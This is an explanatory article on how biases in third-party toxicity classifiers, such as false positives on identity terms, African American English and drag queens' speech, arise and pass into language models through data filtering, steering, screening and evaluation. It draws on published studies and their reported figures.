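# How bias in third-party toxicity classifiers passes into language model safety, and whether causal methods can remove it

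## Toxicity classifiers and where language model developers use them

A toxicity classifier is a machine learning model that scores how likely people are to judge a text rude, hateful or abusive. Websites began using these classifiers in the late 2010s to help moderators sort reader comments. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, later began using the scores to filter the text a model learns from, steer the model away from abusive phrasing, screen conversations with the finished model, and grade what it writes. Many developers rely on a third-party classifier, which they did not train and usually cannot inspect or retrain.

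Toxicity classifiers' mistakes affect some groups more than others. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in early tests Perspective, the best-known classifier, scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. It also misses much of the hate aimed at marginalised groups. A language model built using Perspective can pick up both kinds of error. Some researchers propose removing them with causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would happen if one factor changed and everything else stayed the same.

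### From annotated comments to a score

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, describes toxicity in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that would probably drive someone out of a discussion. For its public datasets, Jigsaw typically showed each comment to up to ten annotators, who rated it "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic", according to the documentation of Unitary's *Detoxify*, an open classifier trained on the data. In one of the datasets, Civil Comments, annotators did not see the message a comment replied to, according to TensorFlow's catalogue entry.

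The ratings then become numbers. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that if seven of ten people call a comment toxic, a system might learn to predict a 70% likelihood that a reader will find it toxic. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions come close to the annotators' ratings across the whole collection. Training does not use the definition of toxicity itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that the company's own traditional classifiers likewise have to infer the policy behind the labels from what the flagged examples have in common.

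The finished classifier gives new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 rarely means that eight in ten readers would object. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, which is not true of any real forum. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only 50% of participants agreed with Perspective about content that it rated 90% likely to be toxic. Other products use the same range for other quantities. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes scores calibrated to the likelihood that a text belongs to a category. According to AWS's *Score definitions*, Amazon's safety filter returns one of six values from 0 to 1 for the strength of the match.

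A user acts on a score by picking a threshold and flagging every text that scores above it. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for Detoxify and 0.5 for two other open classifiers. Researchers using Perspective have often used 0.7, in many cases without reporting it.

### False positives and misses

In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, three members of the company that makes Detoxify report that their classifier scores the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" at 99.7% for toxicity, but at 0.05% without the word "stupid". At any commonly used threshold, the first version is a false positive, a harmless text that the classifier flags. The opposite error is a miss, an abusive text that the classifier doesn't flag.

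Counting either error requires a reference judgement, which is a verdict on each text from a source other than the classifier, such as informed members of the community concerned. The invented counts below illustrate uneven error. A classifier scores 1,000 comments about group A and 1,000 about group B. Each set contains 900 harmless and 100 abusive comments, according to the reference judgement.

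| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, flagged (false positives) | 45 | 180 |
| Harmless, passed | 855 | 720 |
| Abusive, flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Abusive, passed (misses) | 20 | 40 |

The false positive rate is 5% for group A (45 of 900) and 20% for group B (180 of 900). Group B also gets less protection, since the classifier misses 40% of the abuse aimed at it, compared with 20% for group A. Three quarters of the flags on comments about group B are wrong. A developer who looks only at the pooled result sees that the classifier is right on 1,715 of 2,000 texts, about 86%, and may be satisfied with it. Changing the threshold would not fix both errors for group B, because a higher threshold flags fewer harmless comments but misses more abuse, and a lower one does the reverse. When both error rates are higher for one group, the cause is that the classifier's scores are worse at separating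 abusive texts about that group from harmless ones.

### The tools and what a user can inspect

Jigsaw launched Perspective API, a free service, in 2017 and will run it until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A user sends text to Jigsaw's servers and receives a toxicity score, and can also request scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model's design and its proprietary training set of 38 million records, mostly English, which Jigsaw drew from the service's own traffic and had human annotators label. Users can read the papers and the model's published documentation, but they cannot examine the annotators' backgrounds or keep using a fixed version of the model. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the model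 without a public changelog, and that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention.

Unlike Perspective, Detoxify is open, and anyone can download its models, training code and labelled comments. Laura Hanu built it at Unitary, a content-moderation company, by training existing language models on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised. The labels still reflect Jigsaw's judgements, as do the two other open classifiers just mentioned from *"You" Is Not Toxic*. A developer who replaces Perspective with one of these classifiers can inspect the model, but its notion of toxicity is much the same.

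HateBERT comes from universities in Groningen, Turin and Passau. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) took BERT, a general language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and continued its training on about 1.5 million messages from Reddit communities banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. Given a sentence beginning "Women are" with the last word hidden, BERT ranked "excluded" and "encouraged" highest, while HateBERT ranked insults highest. HateBERT becomes a classifier only when someone trains it further on labelled examples, and Caselli and colleagues warn that it then takes on the biases of those labels. The team released both the model and the messages.

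A moderation endpoint is a web address that receives text from a program and returns a verdict, usually by category of harm. OpenAI's is free and covers thirteen categories, including hate, harassment and self-harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the sources of the training data in general terms and reports accuracy by category on a scale where 1 is perfect, with 0.950 for sexual content, 0.790 for hate and 0.637 for threatening harassment. It states that the model may be biased towards certain demographic attributes but gives no error rates by group, so a user would need to collect their own texts and reference judgements to fill in the table above for this classifier. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that rules that depend on its scores may need recalibrating.

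Guard models are classifiers, often language models themselves, that screen the inputs or outputs of a deployed model. Several take a written policy as part of their input, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Developers can download gpt-oss-safeguard, give it rules and a text, and read its verdict and reasoning. They can also change a rule without retraining the model. This is a gain in openness, but how the model applies a word like "demeaning" still depends on training that the policy's author did not control. Hartmann and colleagues object that guard models let whoever writes the prompt define harm, and that users keep no better record of prompts than of models. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

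### Four points of use

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text. Many developers filter that collection first. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts the filters into lists of blocked web addresses, lists of forbidden words, and classifiers. With a classifier, the developer scores every document and drops those above a threshold. A false positive removes a harmless document before training, and people who later use the model cannot see that it is missing. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for Perspective, warned in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that because people so often harass certain groups online, removing toxic text can also remove too much discussion of those groups.

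Researchers measure the damage with the model's loss, the average penalty for its predictions on a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a low loss means good prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in twenty, its loss is about 3.0 and its perplexity is 20, the same as for a random guess among twenty equally likely tokens. The loss gap is a changed model's loss on a set of texts minus the original model's loss on the same texts. A loss gap of 0.2 on texts in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English used by many African Americans, would mean that the changed model's perplexity on those texts is about 22% higher.

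Developers can also use a classifier to steer or reward a model. For the language model PaLM 2, Google's developers used Perspective scores to add control tokens to part of the training text. These tokens mark how toxic a passage is, so that a developer can later ask for less toxic text. Arnett and colleagues cite this use of Perspective as an example of reliance on a closed product. In reinforcement learning, the classifier affects the model more directly. It scores the model's output, a high score lowers the reward, and training makes similar phrasings rarer. A false positive therefore makes the model use a harmless phrasing less often, even when a user would want it. Both methods are forms of detoxification, which means any change to a language model intended to make it produce less toxic text.

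After deploying a model, developers can use a classifier to screen what users type and what the model answers. At this stage, false positives affect users directly by blocking them or withholding an answer. OpenAI advises developers to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions, and notes that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Some screening uses two layers. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. The reasoning model can overturn the classifiers' false positives, but it never receives the texts they missed.

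Developers also use the same scores to grade models, which doesn't change any text. The standard test, RealToxicityPrompts, comes from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington and consists of sentence openings designed to provoke toxic continuations. The tested model completes them, and Perspective scores the results. A false positive makes the grade wrong, so a model that writes harmlessly about gay people can look more toxic than one that avoids the subject.

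### Which uses are current

Toxicity filtering is still common among developers who publish their training data, and other organisations' judgements of what is toxic still shape it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, was filtered with two ready-made classifiers trained on Jigsaw's 2018 labels. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers trained their own classifiers for nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each, but the labels came mainly from PleIAs, a Paris company. Meta's Llama 3.1 generated those labels, following instructions that Arnett and colleagues had refined against human ratings of only 15 passages. PleIAs's own classifier, Celadon, filtered *Common Corpus* (2025) before its release.

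Smaller projects also filter their data for toxicity. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose developers discard documents if too large a share of their words is on a public list of obscenities. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) sets aside 498,892 documents in its Hindi collection, about 0.6% of the total, because they have high toxicity scores. OpenDCAI's data-preparation toolkit still offers Perspective as a filter. By default, its *PerspectiveFilter* (2025) keeps only texts that score 0.5 or less.

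The evidence on large commercial laboratories is older and does not establish what they do now. Vasserman said in 2023 that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to help evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. OpenAI said in 2025 that its safety training teaches its main reasoning models the company's written policies directly, and that its own classifiers provide further protection. It also said that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of computing power in some recent launches. By comparison, steering models with an off-the-shelf toxicity score seems to be an older practice, since the best-known cases date from 2023 or before.

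Screening is the use that is most clearly still current. OpenAI's current developer guide shows how to request moderation scores in the same API call that generates an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its newest models. The classifier is OpenAI's own, so it is a third-party classifier for every other company that builds a product on the service.

Perspective will be available for grading for only a few more weeks. The documentation for garak, a tool for testing language models, still lists detectors that call the service. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights.

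## How a toxicity classifier becomes biased

A classifier can make more errors for some groups than for others, as in the invented table above, for three reasons, each of which needs a different fix. The training texts may be a skewed sample, their labels may be wrong, or the definition of toxicity may not suit the speech that the classifier judges.

"I am a gay man" is harmless, and most annotators would label it so. A classifier may still flag it because the word "gay" appeared so often in toxic training comments. This kind of error is called co-occurrence bias. Adding harmless texts that contain the word to the training data should reduce it.

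In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" means the same as "I saw him yesterday." Annotators who don't know this may label the sentence offensive, and a classifier trained to reproduce their labels will learn the same error. This is called label bias. Having the same annotators label more AAE would add more wrong labels, so the labels have to be corrected.

A drag queen might greet a friend online with "You look hideous, bitch," and both would understand it as affectionate. Annotators who apply Jigsaw's definition would still be correct to call it rude, because the definition leaves out who is speaking to whom. More examples or more careful annotators therefore wouldn't fix the problem. The developer would have to change what the classifier measures, or give it information beyond the text.

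### Co-occurrence bias

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the high scores for "I am a gay man" to the training data. The team, at Jigsaw, had trained its classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Bayes' rule turns these shares into the probability that a comment containing the word is toxic:

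P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay")

In the team's test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), so a classifier that flagged all of them would have been right more often than wrong. The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer", 19% for "muslim" and 11% for "black", so the problem is much worse for some identity terms (words that name a social group) than for others.

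A classifier could do better by using the rest of the sentence, but Dixon and colleagues argue that training does not push it to learn this when the data contain too few harmless uses of the word. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which may have raised the score of a five-word sentence further.

To measure the bias, the team wrote sentence templates and filled them with identity terms from a list of 51. One harmless template was "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and one toxic template was "[term] people are gross and universally terrible". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because every term went into the same templates, a difference in error rates between terms has to come from how the classifier responds to the term. The team summed these differences:

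false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|, over all terms t

FPR is the false positive rate on the whole set, and FPR(t) is the rate on sentences containing the term t. A sum of zero would mean the classifier treats all the terms alike. A second sum does the same for false negative rates.

Both sums depend on the chosen threshold. The AUC, a common measure that does not, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But calculating the AUC separately for each group can hide bias. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that gave inflated scores to all comments containing the word "short", toxic or not. The classifier still ranked those comments well against each other, with an AUC of 0.93, the same as for comments containing "tall". They therefore introduced the pinned AUC, which mixes comments about one group with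 an equal number from the whole collection. To score well, a classifier then has to rank harmless comments about short people below toxic comments about everyone else. The pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for "tall".

The team then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, that contained the worst-affected terms, and matched them to the comments by length. The false positive sum fell by 29% and the sum for misses by 16%, while the AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding 4,620 random passages instead did not help. The comparison is good evidence that the skewed sample caused part of the bias, though about 70% of the false positive disparity remained.

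*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) warns that the synthetic sentences in template tests may not predict results on real discussions and cover only the terms someone thought to list. The accompanying dataset contains 1.8 million real forum comments, and human raters marked which identities appeared in 450,000 of them.

Dixon and colleagues also assumed that the labels of their templates were correct, whereas Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) had five trained annotators judge every sentence in *HateCheck*. If fewer than four annotators agreed with a sentence's intended label, the team dropped the template that produced it. The remaining 3,728 sentences test 29 abilities, which the team chose partly by interviewing staff of organisations that work on online hate.

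Röttger and colleagues ran the test on four classifiers around the end of 2020. Perspective, using its identity-attack score with a threshold of 0.5, wrongly flagged 16% of neutral statements such as "I live with two [group]" and 46% of positive ones such as "I love [group]". It also flagged more than 80% of sentences that object to hate, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." Two others were BERT models with the same design, trained on different collections of tweets. One flagged 79% of the neutral statements and the other 41%. Much of that error must therefore come from the training data. The fourth classifier, a commercial product named SiftNinja, flagged none of the neutral or positive statements, but it caught only 9% of the hateful sentences.

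The pattern has persisted beyond these models. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) gave toxic-bert, an older open classifier from Unitary, the sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady." The sentence scored 0.68 for toxicity. With "Muslim" in place of "Christian", it scored 0.90, so a website that removes text scoring above 0.7 would remove only the second version. This single pair of sentences illustrates the bias but doesn't measure how common it is.

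### Label bias

Balancing the sample assumes that annotators label harmless text correctly. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) questioned this assumption for AAE. They report that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although AAE speakers understand the first sentence as harmless too. To see whether labels could explain such gaps, they examined two collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled and that researchers often use to train hate-speech classifiers. One is from 2017 and has about 25,000 tweets, and the other is from 2018 and has about 100,000.

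A statistical model used the words of each tweet to estimate how likely it was to be in AAE. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the 2017 collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the 2018 collection, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The team also recalculated the correlations repeatedly, each time leaving out the tweets that contained a particular word. Almost all of the correlations persisted, so no single swear word was responsible for them.

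Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its errors, treating the annotators' labels as correct. They compared the errors on AAE with those on "white-aligned" English, meaning tweets whose wording is typical of areas with mostly white residents.

| Error, judged by the annotators' labels | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 tweets: not offensive, flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
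| 2017 tweets: offensive or hateful, passed | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 2018 tweets: not abusive, flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 tweets: abusive, hateful or spam, passed | 4.2% | 30.5% |

On the 2017 tweets, overall accuracy was higher for AAE, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is probably because annotators had labeled most of the AAE tweets offensive, so a classifier that flags nearly everything in AAE usually matches their labels. A developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

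The false positives in the table are tweets that the annotators had not labeled offensive or abusive, so label bias alone cannot explain them. When annotators label much AAE as offensive, ordinary features of the dialect often occur in tweets with that label, and the classifier learns to flag tweets with those features, including ones that the annotators did not label offensive or abusive. Label bias therefore creates co-occurrence bias, and balancing the sample without correcting the labels does not remove the cause.

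The disparity carried over to other tweets. In a much larger collection, the two classifiers rated AAE tweets offensive or abusive more than twice as often as white-aligned ones. In another collection, users had reported their own race, so the comparison did not rely on software to guess the dialect. The classifier trained on the 2017 tweets rated tweets by African American users in that collection offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white users.

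Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators' ignorance of the dialect affected the labels, using 1,351 tweets from the two collections. They split online workers into three groups. The control group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the third was told that the author was probably Black if the tweet's wording suggested it. The instructions for the second and third groups added that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Five workers in each group rated each tweet.

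In the control group, 42.5% of ratings said that an AAE tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when workers knew the dialect and 30.1% when they knew the author's likely race. Workers in the control group said the tweet offended them personally 26.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for those who knew the likely race. Knowing only the dialect made no statistically significant difference to how often workers said they were personally offended.

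All three groups rated the same tweets, so the tweets' content cannot explain the change, but the actual cause is less clear. The instructions practically told workers that some of the words were harmless, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers were white. The experiment included no reference judgement from AAE speakers, so it shows that the labels depend on what annotators know but not which labels are right.

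Choosing annotators with relevant expertise does not obviously solve the problem. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter collections, some labelled by researchers, some by online workers and one by feminist and anti-racist activists. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by people who mostly wrote African American English (AAE) and by people who mostly wrote white-aligned English. The classifiers used eleven categories, such as "hate", "harassment" and "sexism", and put a significantly larger share of the AAE tweets than of the white-aligned tweets in nine of them. The classifier trained on the 2017 collection labelled 17.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. The one trained on the activists' labels flagged AAE tweets as sexist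 almost twice as often as white-aligned tweets.

These results cannot be attributed to the labels alone, because the samples were also skewed. The tweets in the 2017 collection came from a Twitter search for words on a list of hate terms. Some of those words are common in AAE, so the search returned a disproportionate number of AAE tweets containing words that annotators tend to call offensive.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. In a second study, with 173 participants and 571 posts, conservatives rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Recruiting more Black annotators may therefore do less to reduce bias against AAE than choosing annotators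 by what they know and believe, although the first study had only five AAE posts and about 80 Black participants.

The effect of beliefs was much larger for posts that expressed prejudice against Black people. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). A classifier trained on such people's labels learns to miss abuse. In a small pilot on the 571 posts, Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the ratings of participants high on the scale (0.29) than with those of participants low on it (0.17), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Label bias can thus make a classifier more likely both to flag harmless posts by members of a group and to miss abuse directed at that group.

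### A definition that does not fit the speech

Some disagreements would remain even if every annotator knew the dialect and had no prejudice. One example is what linguists call mock impoliteness, the playful insults that some LGBTQ people exchange to build solidarity and prepare for real hostility. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran Perspective on tweets by well-known American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts received higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. When the researchers read the tweets, they found conventionally offensive words that had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech.

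Comparing accounts in this way doesn't give an error rate, since white nationalists also tweet about ordinary things. But the ranking makes sense if toxicity means rudeness. An insult between friends is rude in form, though it doesn't meet the other half of Jigsaw's definition because it drives nobody out of the discussion. One of the posts that Sap and colleagues used to test views of anti-Black language reads "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", which contains no rude words. A Black reader who is used to such remarks might well stay in the discussion, and the post would then not count as toxic under a strict reading of the definition.

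Even with a better definition, a classifier that receives only the text faces a mathematical limit. The best score it can give is an average over the situations in which people write that text:

best score = Σ P(toxic | text, situation) × P(situation | text), over all situations

Suppose an insulting greeting is abusive in 90% of its uses between strangers and 5% of its uses between friends, and the two kinds of use are equally common in the training data. If the classifier sees only the text, the best score it can give the greeting is 0.475, whoever is speaking. A threshold of 0.4 then flags every use, including those between friends, and a threshold of 0.5 allows every use, including those between strangers. More training data would only make the classifier's estimate of the same average more precise.

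The same problem is worse with reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted as their own words. All four classifiers got most of HateCheck's 81 harmless sentences with such words wrong. The two BERT models were right on 39.5% and 33.3%, Perspective on 28.4% and SiftNinja on 18.5%. But all four correctly classified at least 98% of harmless sentences with ordinary swearing, such as "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here."

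Some of these errors could be fixed without a new definition. "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless whoever writes it, and a classifier could learn this from enough similar sentences. Results also varied sharply with the training data. For the form of the n-word ending in "-a", which many African Americans use casually, one BERT model judged 89.5% of the harmless sentences correctly, while the other BERT model and Perspective got every one wrong. That second BERT model was trained on the 2018 tweets, in which Sap and colleagues had found in 2019 that this word was among the strongest predictors of the label "hateful", so the labels are a more likely cause here than the definition.

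Toxicity is hard to define when the judgment depends on who is speaking. Davidson and colleagues ask what a moderator should do when a white user directs the same word at a Black user. They conclude that a single standard that ignores context is inappropriate, but that researchers have not agreed on how to build an alternative.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, attribute both false positives and misses to classifiers scoring a message by how it looks instead of what it does. They give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is sinister from an unknown adult but innocent from an older sibling planning a surprise. This account describes the finished classifier well but is less useful for choosing a repair, because a classifier can come to rely on the surface of a text through a skewed sample, wrong labels or lack of context.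 Only the last of these requires giving the classifier information about who is speaking.

### Whether groups differ in real rates of toxic speech

A higher flag rate does not prove bias. If people who write in AAE posted more abuse than others, an accurate classifier would flag more of their tweets. In 2019, Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in every dialect, and noted that testing this assumption would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. Davidson and colleagues say they cannot rule out real differences between their two sets of tweets.

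The most recent benchmark for AAE is open to the same objection. In November 2025 Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets that a statistical model had identified as AAE and 10,000 that it had identified as standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English, and the average identity hate score was almost nine times as high for AAE. AAE tweets also crossed every threshold more often, except at the extreme ends of the scale. Ghimire counts these crossings as false positives, which assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The benchmark therefore shows that an open classifier still scores the two dialects very differently, but not how much of the gap is error. Toxic-bert is also old, and its makers now recommend a successor that Ghimire did not test.

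To control for real differences between the two groups of tweets, Davidson and colleagues compared tweets that contain the same suspicious word. The form of the n-word ending in "-a", for instance, appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and only 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, which alone could produce part of the disparity. Among tweets containing that word, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on the 2017 tweets called 57.8% of these AAE tweets hateful, against 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. Other gaps persisted. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the 2018 tweets called AAE tweets hateful 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones. Word choice therefore explains only some of the original disparity. The control is rough, because the rest of each tweet still differs.

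False positive rates answer the objection more directly than flag rates. They cover only harmless texts, so a group doesn't get a higher rate simply by writing more abuse. In the 2017 tweets, the false positive rate was 46.3% for AAE and 9.0% for the comparison group. These rates rely on biased annotators' judgments of which tweets were harmless, which probably makes the AAE figure too low. If the annotators wrongly called some AAE tweets offensive, the classifier, which was trained to agree with them, will have flagged nearly all of those too, but the table doesn't count them as false positives.

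The experiment on annotators' knowledge avoids this objection by holding the text constant. Every group of workers rated the same tweets, so real differences between dialects could not have affected the result. The experiment establishes that label bias exists, but not how much of the disparity in the classifiers it accounts for. For identity terms, researchers can also test the classifier itself on matched sentences, as Dixon and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues did. The toxic share is the same for every group by design, so any difference in error between groups comes from the classifier.

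The newest test on contrasting sentences suggests that better models improve results unevenly across languages. In 2026 Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models, in eleven languages. They measured how well each system ranked hateful sentences above similar-looking harmless ones, and compared the result with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The system scored below the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. One system had its highest false positive rate and its highest miss rate in the same language.

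## Filtering training data with a biased classifier

A classifier used to filter training data removes some harmless text that the model could have learned from, and leaves in the abuse it misses. In the invented example of comments about two groups, a model trained on the filtered data would get 875 comments about group A but only 760 about group B. Filtering would reduce the share of abusive comments from 10% for both groups to 2.3% for group A and 5.3% for group B.

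This arithmetic isn't enough to determine how much filtering harms a real model, because models generalise. A model that never saw a page about a gay couple's wedding could still learn most of the relevant language from other pages. To measure the harm, researchers have to train models on filtered and unfiltered text and compare them.

### A model trained on filtered text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in a network) on C4, a collection of about 365 million English web pages. They then trained the same design from scratch on three smaller versions of C4, which left out every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively.

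These thresholds are far stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 that the team considered advisable for moderating comments. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, so nearly everything the filters removed was text that Perspective rated as probably harmless. Welbl and colleagues also warn that Jigsaw optimised its bias corrections for higher scores, so strict filtering may undo some of their benefit.

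The team measured toxicity by generating 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each sentence opening in RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the probability that Perspective scored at least one of the 25 above 0.5.

| Highest score allowed in training | Documents kept | After toxic openings | After non-toxic openings | With no opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
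| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

For toxic prompts, removing the highest-scoring 15% of C4 documents reduced the toxicity of the model's output about half as much as the strictest filter did. The strictest filter removed another 63% of C4.

The team also tried two methods that don't change the training data. One generates up to four continuations and keeps the first that a separate classifier scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passes. The other, called PPLM, adjusts the model's internal state as it generates text to make a low toxicity score more likely. Combining the strictest training filter with the first method cut the rate to 8% after toxic openings and 1% after non-toxic ones. Adding PPLM did not lower either figure.

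### What the filtered model failed to learn

The strictest filter made the model worse at predicting text in general. Its overall loss was roughly that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size, with 417 million parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. But the losses on two sets of C4 test documents show that the damage was uneven.

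| Model | Loss on documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss on documents scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, filtered at 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 2.55 | 2.91 |

The filtered model still did better than the small one on low-scoring documents but did much worse on high-scoring ones, so filtering had not simply produced a weaker model. The loss gap of 0.17 on low-scoring text corresponds to an increase in perplexity of about 19%, while the gap of 0.90 on high-scoring text corresponds to perplexity about two and a half times as high.

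Developers want some of this from a toxicity filter, since the high-scoring documents include real abuse. Welbl and colleagues looked for unwanted damage using Wikipedia sentences about people, which are rarely abusive. They used 3,204 sentences about male and female actors and 7,657 about Americans of European, African, Asian and Hispanic descent.

Filtering did more than exaggerate the model's existing weaknesses. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but raised the loss for women more. It also worsened predictions of text about the three ethnic minorities more than predictions of text about European Americans. The loss gap was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best, with a loss of 3.46 against 3.68 for European Americans.

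To study dialect, the team compared 10,000 tweets that an automatic detector labeled as African American English (AAE) with 10,000 that it labeled as white-aligned English. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others. The unfiltered model already predicted AAE much less well, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77, or a perplexity of about 252 against 118. Filtering widened the gap, and Xu and colleagues found the same effect with other detoxification methods that year.

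Using loss gaps removes the difference that existed before filtering, but it doesn't isolate the classifier's bias, because the strictest filter also left the model with only 22% of the documents. Having less data might by itself harm a rare dialect more than a common one. A comparison model trained on a random 22% of C4 would have separated the two effects, but Welbl and colleagues did not report one. The results by toxicity score suggest that the choice of documents mattered as well as their number, because a random cut would be unlikely to harm high-scoring text so much more than other text.

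A developer who only read samples of the model's writing could easily overlook all this. Human raters found the filtered models' text almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the opening as the original model's.

### What human raters found

Perspective both filtered the training data and scored the model's output, so the fall in toxicity needed an independent check. Welbl and colleagues had 49 raters judge whether the model's continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt, with at least three rating each text. The average human ratings broadly agreed with Perspective's scores, so filtering did make the model less toxic as well as lowering its scores.

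The raters and the classifier disagreed most about the highest-scoring texts. Raters judged far fewer of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied, and the disagreement grew as the team applied stronger detoxification. After the strongest measures, most of these texts were false positives, although the combination of all three methods left only three texts in this range. One continuation that scored 0.90 described a beer with "a hint of spiciness". Another, at 0.95, advertised music lessons and used the word "spiccato", a bowing technique. Both words begin with the letters of an ethnic slur, which may explain the scores.

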